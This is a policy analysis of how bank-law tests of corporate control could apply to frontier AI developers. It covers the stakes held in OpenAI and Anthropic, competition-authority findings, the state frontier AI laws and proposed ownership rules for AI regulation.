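OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business underneath it. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, the Foundation held about 26 percent of the equity, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also got a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

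The Foundation controls OpenAI Group on any reading of the Act, because it alone appoints the company's directors and it can remove them. Delaware's attorney general relied on both powers when she decided not to oppose the reorganisation. The Foundation would still meet the director test if its 26 percent stake changed. It also counts as a company under the Act, whose definition includes nonprofit corporations. Congress exempted charities in 1956 but removed the exemption in 1966.

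Microsoft's classification depends on what its OpenAI shares can vote on, which neither company's announcement explained. If they are voting securities, Microsoft's 27 percent stake met the voting test in October 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was raising another $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If all of that money bought new shares at that price, the number of shares would have grown by about 15 percent and Microsoft's stake would have fallen to 23.5 percent.

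That still might not take Microsoft below 25 percent. The 27 percent was a diluted figure, meaning the total included shares that other people could get from options and similar instruments. Regulation Y leaves those shares out. If they made up 6 percent or more of the diluted total, Microsoft would be back at 25 percent or more. Whether it controlled OpenAI would then depend on how many employees had exercised their options.

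Even below 25 percent, Microsoft would face a presumption of control because of its cloud business with OpenAI. As part of the 2025 deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Even if OpenAI spread the purchases over 20 years, which is probably far too long, it would spend $12.5 billion a year. Its annual expenses would have to exceed $625 billion for that to be under 2 percent of the total.

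The better reading may be that Microsoft's shares are nonvoting. The Foundation alone appoints directors, and a security that gives its holder no vote on directors counts as voting only if the holder can vote on operations or other significant policies. It is arguable whether a right to vote on mergers would make the shares voting, since mergers are not among the regulation's examples of protective votes. If Microsoft has no voting securities, the Act presumes that it doesn't control OpenAI. Its cloud contract and any vetoes would then create no presumption of control, and its equity is below the one-third that would create one.

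Microsoft was closer to that limit before the reorganisation. The two companies put its earlier stake at 32.5 percent, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to reorganise, which gave Microsoft real influence, though that requirement may have come from the terms of its old investment rather than a continuing veto. There is no public information on whether Microsoft has any vetoes now.

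Two of Microsoft's other ties to OpenAI would count for little. Microsoft had a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 to July 2024, but observers aren't director representatives under the 2020 rule, so the seat would not have mattered. Microsoft also reports its share of OpenAI's results under the equity method, without consolidating the company. The Federal Reserve Board considered presuming control when an investor uses that method, but decided against it.

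The same questions would apply to OpenAI's newer investors. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, which would buy about 6 percent of the company at that round's valuation. If the shares carry votes, Amazon would fall in the lowest tier, where cloud business worth at least 10 percent of OpenAI's expenses would create a presumption of control. Under the bank tests, Amazon could then count as controlling two competing developers.

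### Developers inside a larger company

The tests are easy to apply when another company owns all of a developer. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of Google DeepMind and plainly controls it. SpaceX has controlled xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in the same way since acquiring it in February 2026. Meta develops its models itself, so the question is who controls Meta. Individuals whose shares carry extra votes are at the top of all three companies. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) compares SpaceX's shares with those of Alphabet's founders. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's votes. Because these people aren't companies, the Act wouldn't cover them unless they hold their shares through a corporation or a long-lasting trust, as rich founders often do.

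The table brings the results together.

| Owner | Route to control | Result | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | All of Class T; elects four of seven directors | Control, if the trust is a company | Whether its terms require it to end |
| Founder LLC (Anthropic) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | Control | None that would change the result |
| Amazon (Anthropic) | Class N shares and convertible notes | Control if the look-through applies; otherwise presumed not to control | Whether the charter limits how holders can sell Class N |
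| Google (Anthropic) | Class N shares and cloud contract | Presumed control if the look-through applies; otherwise presumed not to control | The same, and any blacked-out vetoes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all directors | Control | None that would change the result |
| Microsoft (OpenAI) | About 27 percent of equity in 2025; cloud contract | Control or presumed control if its shares vote; otherwise presumed not to control | Its voting rights and current percentage |
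| Alphabet (Google DeepMind), SpaceX (xAI) | Full ownership | Control | None |
| Controlling founders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Shares with extra votes | Outside the Act as individuals | Whether they hold shares through companies or trusts |

### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have examined the same partnerships to decide whether they count as mergers. A minority investment counts only if it gives the investor enough influence over the other company. Between 2023 and 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide this for three AI partnerships.

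British law has three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, where the investor determines the company's policy in practice. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to affect policy relevant to the company's behavior in the market. The CMA usually expects to find material influence above 25 percent of the votes and may examine any stake of 15 percent or more. It can examine smaller stakes if other facts suggest influence, such as board seats or the company's dependence on the investor for money or supplies. De facto control is close to the "actual control" that Davis Polk thought Congress had in mind in 1970, while material influence is closer to the Federal Reserve Board's present reading of controlling influence.

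The CMA decided the Microsoft and OpenAI case in March 2025, after investigating for more than a year. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, when it invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. It did not think Microsoft had since gained de facto control, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft's computing power. Because the level of control had not recently changed, there was no merger to review, and the CMA did not decide whether the partnership raised competition concerns.

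The bank tests would probably not have identified the influence over OpenAI that, according to the CMA, Microsoft gained in 2019. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no ordinary voting shares in it. Because Microsoft held less than 5 percent of the votes, its role as OpenAI's main supplier would not have created a presumption of control. The Federal Reserve Board could still have tried to prove a controlling influence from the facts, but it would have had to overcome the Act's presumption that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

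By contrast, the CMA decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It did not find that Google's nonvoting shares and its role as a supplier and distributor let Google affect Anthropic's commercial policy. Under the bank tests, Google could be presumed to have control because of what a future buyer of its Anthropic shares might be able to do, which is unrelated to the CMA's reasons. The two companies' ties have also grown a great deal since the decision, as the $121.3 billion commitment covers a period that began in April 2026.

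The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the three partnerships without asking whether anyone had legal control. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information, and its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* a year later. According to the report, the investors received significant equity stakes, shares of the developers' revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it costly for a developer to switch to another cloud, and could give the investor sensitive technical and business information that its rivals couldn't get.

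Many of these ties have counterparts in the 2020 rule. Some of the control rights could well be limiting contractual rights, and the cloud spending is a business relationship, though neither would matter for an investor with less than 5 percent of the votes. But the rule has no presumption for an investor that learns a competitor's secrets by running the computers the competitor uses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners may gain insights that help their competing products. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the FTC's chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

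The CMA did not reach the question of influence in its third case. In September 2024 it decided that it could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK revenue was no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any relevant UK market was too small. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so the CMA would be unlikely to rule out a review on those grounds again.

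## Which parts of the bank test would work in AI law

How well a definition of control works depends on what the law uses it for. An AI law might use it for at least three purposes, and different mistakes matter for each.

A law could require a regulator to vet owners before they gain power over a frontier AI developer, much as the Board vets the buyer of a bank. Missing an unfit owner would be a worse mistake than reviewing a harmless investor, because the damage is hard to undo once an unfit owner has had access to the developer's models, while a quick review imposes little burden. Investors also need to know before they buy whether they need approval, so the definition of control has to be predictable.

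A law could also give a controlling company legal duties, such as paying for safety measures that its subsidiary can't afford. Counting too many investors as controllers would do more harm here. A shareholder with a tenth of the votes usually can't make a developer delay a model's release, so holding the shareholder responsible for that release would be unfair and wouldn't make anyone safer. If several investors count as controllers, each may also leave those duties to the others.

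Finally, a law could try to expose hidden capture, in which a supplier, a foreign government or a group of shareholders gains power over a developer without appearing to own it. The main risk here is missing cases, and many will involve arrangements that no list anticipates. A broad, open-ended test is suitable if meeting it has mild consequences, such as a duty to disclose the relationship.

The Bank Holding Company Act uses one definition of control for all its requirements, so a company that meets the definition faces all of them at once. British merger law distinguishes three levels of control, and an AI law would do better with at least two. "Control" would mean the power to direct the developer, and would bring legal duties. "Significant influence" would cover weaker ties, and would require only a notice to the regulator, which could then review the investor if it saw a reason to.

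### Control in the state AI laws

Three states have frontier AI laws, and all three laws already rely on control. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

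The laws put their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person". That wording appears in the California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of the three lists of definitions includes "control".

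New York began relying on the term only recently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state first defined large developers by how much computing power they used, and switched to revenue when it amended the law.

The gap makes no difference to Anthropic or OpenAI, which each earn far more than $500 million on their own, but it could matter a lot to a newcomer. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $80 million trains a frontier model, and a cloud company with revenue of $100 billion supplies its computing and owns 30 percent of its stock, all of it nonvoting. If the cloud company controls the start-up, the start-up is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. In Illinois, it must also pay for a yearly audit from 2028. Otherwise, it has lighter duties and isn't subject to the New York and Illinois fines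 of up to $1 million for a first violation.

California's other laws don't settle the question, because they define control in different ways. The state's consumer privacy law uses three tests much like the bank Act's, except that its voting test requires more than 50 percent of a class. The start-up's investor would fail the voting test but might meet the third, "controlling influence", because of its supply contract. *Health and Safety Code section 79875* (Public.Law) requires either a majority of the votes or the power to direct management and policies, which the investor probably lacks. *Financial Code section 1470* (Public.Law), part of the state's banking law, defines an affiliate in almost the same words as SB 53 but, unlike SB 53, refers to another section for the meaning of control.

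The state laws also use control mainly to count revenue. A parent's revenue can make its subsidiary a large developer, but the duties and fines fall on the subsidiary. A group that trains its models in a subsidiary with few assets could therefore limit what a state can collect. The state might argue that the parent is a developer too, since the definition includes anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

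The disclosure rules in New York and Illinois come closer to regulating ownership. A large, privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. If it is publicly traded, it must name only owners of 50 percent or more. Developers must renew the disclosure every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if something important changes. Illinois can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or correct false information.

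OpenAI, which is private, would have to name both the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic, now that it is listed, would not have to name Amazon or Google. It might not have to name the trust that elects most of its directors or the founders' company that casts just over half of the general vote, either. The trust and the founders' company have power but almost no economic stake, and the laws don't specify whether an "interest" means votes or money. Listed companies already disclose large shareholders under securities law, which may be why their threshold is so high. But those rules focus on voting shares, and Amazon and Google hold nonvoting ones.

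California has a procedure that could help close the gap. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definition of a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can check the result. Those criteria favour fixed percentages over an open-ended test.

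The gap could also spread to federal law. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write the three state laws into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress copied the definition of an affiliate without defining control, courts across the country would have to define it.

### Proposals that borrow from banking

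Some scholars have used banking law as a model for AI, but they mostly borrow its separation of banking from commerce. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes separating cloud computing from the businesses that depend on it, including AI models. Their Politico article the same year, *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How*, compares this with the rule that keeps banks out of commerce. A cloud provider could use its power over computing to favour its own businesses, as a bank could with its power over money.

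Narechania and Sitaraman argue that separation is easier to enforce than rules on conduct, because a company either is in the forbidden business or isn't. Their example is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railroads from carrying goods in which they had an interest. But the Act also shows how much a separation rule can depend on an undefined term, in this case "interest." In *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Company* (1909), the Supreme Court decided that a railroad's shares in a coal company did not give it an interest in the coal. Railroads could then keep their mines by putting them in separate companies, until later decisions narrowed this loophole.

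Asad Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Vanderbilt University, 2025) cites the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 as a precedent and includes a sample bill. Under the bill, cloud providers would have to separate from businesses that make AI models and could not share directors or employees with them. A cloud provider also could not knowingly let a foreign adversary control it, whether a government, a company or a citizen. The provider's directors would have to be US citizens, a rule taken from the law on national banks.

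The bill's rule against discrimination applies whether or not a cloud provider controls its customer. The provider could not favour any customer it has invested in or partnered with, so an investor couldn't escape the rule by keeping its stake at 24.9 percent. This wide reach is tolerable because the provider only has to treat the developer like its other customers. It would be much harder to defend if every investor had to guarantee the developer's debts.

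Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), propose regulating AI companies as whole entities, as financial regulators do, instead of regulating particular models or uses. That would make control more important, because the law would have to specify which companies belong to the entity. Other proposals would license developers. The campaign group ControlAI wants an independent federal agency with authority over companies that build the most advanced models, and an article in the legal publication Lawfare describes licences for different stages of development. These proposals concentrate on the developer, while the bank Act is distinctive in requiring regulators to vet the investors behind a company.

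### Counting votes class by class

The bank rule counts each class of voting shares separately. This is worth keeping in AI law because AI developers often give power to shares with little or no economic value, and a test based on economic value would miss Anthropic's trust.

The bank test also treats some investors with very little power as controlling a company. For example, it covers a venture firm that owns a quarter of a share class that elects only one of seven directors. Such results distract a regulator trying to find a developer's real owners.

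An AI law could consider how many directors each class elects. An investor would have significant influence if it had 25 percent of the votes in one or more classes that together elect at least a quarter of the directors. Adding the classes together would stop a company from avoiding the test by dividing its seats among many small classes. Control would require the power to choose most of the directors, or a majority of the votes on mergers and changes to the charter. Anthropic's trust would meet the first control test if it can freely choose its four directors, and the founders' company would meet the second with its 50.1 percent of the general vote.

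The law should also count only votes. The bank rule counts shares as well, so it can treat an outsider with 9 percent of the votes as a controller. A separate test of economic ownership would cover large investors with few votes.

### Options and convertible stock

Cloud companies have put billions of dollars into developers through convertible notes and nonvoting stock that may gain votes later. The bank rule's look-through, which counts those future votes now, is attractive here because a law that counted only current votes could apply too late, after control had already changed.

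But the look-through can treat an investor as having control because of votes it may never get. Each investor's share is also generally calculated as if nobody else converts. If three investors each held notes convertible into 50 million new shares of a developer that had 100 million shares outstanding, the bank rule would treat each as having a third of the company, but if all three converted, each would have 20 percent.

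A better rule would apply when the investor converts or sells. Convertible instruments would not count toward control, but an investor would need approval before any conversion that took it past the threshold. It would also need approval to sell a large block that gained votes on the sale, so that it couldn't pass those votes to a friendly buyer. This would meet the Board's objection that a rise in the share price could suddenly give an investor control, since approval would depend on what the investor did. Managers may still defer to an investor that they expect to convert soon, so the test for significant influence should count any shares the investor could obtain within a year and assume that other investors with the same right also convert.

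### Vetoes and other contract rights

The 2020 rule asks what a contract lets the investor do, whatever the parties call it, and an AI law should do the same. Its list of important decisions needs replacing, however. A veto over dividends or the choice of auditor matters little for AI safety. The bank rule doesn't mention the decisions that matter most:

- whether to train or release a model, and when
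- what the developer's safety framework requires
- who can obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- how the developer divides its computing between safety research and other work
- who runs the company and who heads its safety team

The 5 percent voting threshold would also defeat the presumption's purpose in AI law. The largest outside investors in AI developers often have no votes, and under the bank rule an investor with no votes can hold many vetoes without triggering the presumption. A right to direct, block or delay anything on the list above should count as significant influence, whatever the size of the investor's stake. Ordinary protections, such as a veto over new shares that rank ahead of the investor's own, should not count.

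Some people want developers to give outsiders the power to stop a dangerous release. A good argument against treating those outsiders as owners is that it might discourage such arrangements. The two-level design reduces this problem because a safety body with a veto would only have to notify the regulator. The law could also exempt auditors and public agencies. It should not exempt every veto with a safety purpose, because a competitor with a stake in the developer could easily claim that purpose for its own veto.

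### The 5, 10 and 15 percent tiers

Tiers make the law predictable, and they would meet California's criteria of being simple and easy for outsiders to check. The case for the particular numbers is weaker, because the Board chose 5, 10 and 15 percent after decades of bank cases, and no regulator has comparable experience with AI developers. The tiers also count only votes, so they would put Amazon and Google in the same position as someone with no shares, unless the look-through applied.

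An AI law would need only one tier at first. An investor would have to notify the regulator if it had at least 10 percent of either the votes or the economic ownership and one important tie to the developer, such as a board representative, a shared senior manager or a major supply contract. Because one tie would be enough, an investor couldn't avoid notifying the regulator by keeping several ties just below their limits, as it can under the bank rule. The 10 percent figure would be provisional. After three years, the regulator could compare the notices with what the investors had done and recommend a different figure.

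### Investors that also supply computing

The bank limits on business ties would work badly because almost any investor that was also a serious supplier would exceed them. Suppose a developer spends half of its budget on computing. An investor with 15 percent of the votes would reach the limit by supplying 4 percent of the computing, which is 2 percent of the budget. An investor with 10 percent of the votes could supply just under 10 percent of the computing, and one with 5 percent of the votes could supply just under 20 percent.

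That describes much of the industry. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes AI companies as entangled across chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A presumption that covered nearly every large strategic investor wouldn't help a regulator decide which ones to worry about. It would also miss a supplier with no votes, even one the developer couldn't operate without.

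The idea behind the limits is still sound. A developer that would have to stop work if one company cut off its computing has reason to listen to that company. An AI law should measure this dependence directly. An investor with at least 10 percent of the economic ownership could count as having a major supply contract if it provided more than a third of the developer's computing, or if the developer couldn't replace that computing within six months. The developer would have to report the figures and explain how it would switch suppliers. Its estimate of how long switching would take might be wrong, but the share of computing is fairly easy to check from contracts and bills.

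Some problems with suppliers have nothing to do with control. A cloud provider can learn a competitor's secrets, or give its own models priority when chips are scarce, without owning any shares. The sample bill in *How to Regulate the Cloud* would forbid both practices directly, by barring a provider from using nonpublic information about its customers for other business decisions and from giving scarce computing to companies in which it has invested. Rules like these would address such conflicts better than a wider definition of control.

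### Total equity in companies with large losses

A test of economic ownership is more useful for AI than for banking because many large AI investors hold nonvoting stock. The bank limit of one-third of a company's equity is high enough that most investors would fall below it. The test's weakness is that it calculates stakes from the balance sheet, which can overstate those of preferred shareholders in a company with large losses.

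An AI law should instead count shares as if all preferred stock had converted into common stock, and weight them by their right to share in the company's value. Investors in start-ups divide ownership this way, and accumulated losses don't affect the result. The law should also count convertible notes and contractual rights to a share of revenue, valued at the price of the latest funding round or, for a listed company, at the market price. A private company could manipulate its valuation by selling a few shares at an artificial price, so the regulator would need the power to reject a valuation.

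The law should treat promised money separately. A developer that loses money every month may pay close attention to an investor that has agreed to provide another $10 billion if the developer meets certain targets, even if the investor owns only a tenth of the company. The law could treat such a promise as an important tie if the money covered, for example, more than a quarter of the developer's expected spending over the next year.

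### The presumption of noncontrol

Small investors need an inexpensive way to know that the law doesn't affect them, and a presumption of noncontrol gives them one. But the Bank Holding Company Act grants it to anyone with less than 5 percent of the votes. In AI, that would protect some of the industry's largest investors, and the regulator would have to prove that they have control. Someone who had invested much less money but held 6 percent of the votes wouldn't get the presumption.

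The presumption should cover only investors that have less than 5 percent of the votes, less than 5 percent of the economic ownership, and none of the contract rights listed above. It should not protect an investor that gave the regulator false information. With those changes, most venture funds, employees and members of the public could ignore the law.

### Passivity commitments without an examiner

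Now that a frontier developer is listed, index funds will buy its shares, and accepting a promise to stay passive would be a simple way to let them hold large stakes. But even bank regulators, who have examiners and subpoena power, find it hard to detect private pressure from investors. An AI regulator with neither would be even less likely to learn that an investor had asked a chief executive to release a model early.

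Commitments should be available only to investors that don't supply or compete with the developer, because suppliers and competitors have the most to gain from breaking them. The commitments should be public, and the developer should keep a record of its meetings with the investor.

Illinois law already has two provisions that could replace part of an examiner's work. It requires annual audits by firms with no financial interest in the developer, and these auditors could also check the meeting records. It also protects employees who report violations, but only if they work on serious safety risks. If the law made it a violation for investors to break their commitments, protected employees could report that too, but the state would need to extend the protection to the finance and legal staff who usually deal with investors.

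### Individual owners

The Bank Holding Company Act regulates companies but not individuals who hold shares directly. Excluding individuals makes some sense for rules on capital and business activities, which are hard to apply to a person. It would be a serious mistake in a law meant to vet AI owners, because founders whose shares carry extra votes are among the most powerful people in the industry. A founder could also escape the law by moving shares from a holding company into their own name.

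The New York and Illinois laws start with a better definition of "person", which includes individuals and groups acting in concert, so a founder who controls both a car maker and an AI start-up makes the two companies affiliates. But the definition ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which may leave out a foreign government that owns shares directly. A law against hidden capture should name governments, as Ramzanali's sample bill does.

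If the law covers individuals, lawmakers will have to decide what to do about founders who already have control. Forcing them to sell would be drastic, and might hand control to the company's largest investor. The law could instead require founders to disclose their holdings now, and have the regulator vet the next owner when they sell their shares, give them away or leave them to an heir. The regulator would still need a way to act against a current owner who proved dangerous, probably by asking a court to suspend that owner's voting rights.

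### The cost of raising money

Much of the burden in banking comes from the restrictions that apply once a company has control. A commercial company that controls a bank must give up most of its other businesses. If an AI law required only a notice and a review, a cloud company could invest in a developer and stay in the cloud business. Frontier developers need huge amounts of capital, and their investors could still object that reviews would slow them down or drive money elsewhere. Banks made a similar complaint about the 2020 rule.

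Delay would still be a problem for a developer that was running out of cash. The law could let an investor pay immediately for shares without votes or special rights, and add those rights after approval. Scotiabank bought its stake in KeyCorp in two stages, which shows that large investors can work with such an arrangement. The law could also treat a purchase as approved if the regulator didn't respond within 30 days.

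Cost is a stronger objection to full separation, which would force some companies to sell or spin off whole businesses. *How to Regulate the Cloud* argues that shareholders might gain, because some customers avoid a cloud provider that competes with them. Perhaps they would, but the companies are already free to separate and have chosen not to.

### Gaming the lines

If the threshold is 10 percent, some investors will buy 9.9 percent to stay below it. Brookings' *Congress Must Pass a New Federal Law on AI Governance* makes a related criticism of a draft House bill that separates AI developers from companies that deploy AI, arguing that rigid categories invite evasion when the same company does both.

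An investor that stops at 9.9 percent and gives up its vetoes does have less power, so staying below the threshold isn't always evasion. The danger is that some investors will stay below it and keep their power in another form. The law therefore needs an open-ended test to back up the fixed ones, so that the regulator can act on arrangements nobody foresaw. Under that test, the regulator should have to prove significant influence, and the finding should apply only to the future unless the investor had hidden the facts. Investors could then rely on the published thresholds in good faith.

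### The regulator's discretion

A government could use an open-ended test against developers it dislikes or to favour their rivals, and developers have recent reasons to worry about this. In June 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration in effect restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Claims Journal (2026) reported that both companies called the government's actions excessive. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

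These events also weaken the objection, because they show how much discretion the government has when no statute sets a test. A law could limit that discretion by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a hearing and an appeal to a court, most of which the bank Act already provides. The law should also state how strong an influence must be to count as control. Congress left that open in 1970, and the Board and its critics still disagree about it.

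### No agency like the Board

The most serious of these objections is that AI law lacks a suitable agency. The Board can examine banks and their parents, demand reports under oath and draw on decades of precedent. It can also act when it finds no control. In its explanation of the 2020 rule, the Federal Reserve notes that the Board can review a contract that may threaten a bank's safety, even if the contract doesn't give the investor control. An AI regulator without general supervisory powers would lack this alternative and be tempted to stretch the definition of control to cover any relationship that worried it.

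One idea is a body like FINRA, the organisation through which US securities brokers regulate themselves under government oversight. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that the White House was reviewing such a plan. A version described in Lawfare would bind all frontier developers but give foreign ones no votes or board seats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that industry funding would create conflicts of interest. The conflict would be particularly sharp in decisions about ownership, since developers could help decide who may invest in their competitors. A self-regulatory body might collect ownership reports, but a public agency should approve or reject owners.

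New York may have the best existing base for applying a control test to AI developers. Its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers and so already deals with questions of control. Developers fund the office but don't run it. The RAISE Act's rulemaking section might let the office define "control" without waiting for the legislature. At the federal level, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases for national security risks, but it has no general power over American investors.

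Some of the tests don't need a specialist agency. Ramzanali's sample bill relies on the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private lawsuits. Courts could likewise apply rules on votes, directors and economic ownership, and a state could start collecting ownership reports at once. Judging vetoes, dependence on a supplier or a promise of passivity takes staff who can read confidential contracts and question the people involved. Until an agency has such staff, a legislature could require investors to disclose those ties, but it should not attach heavy legal duties to them.
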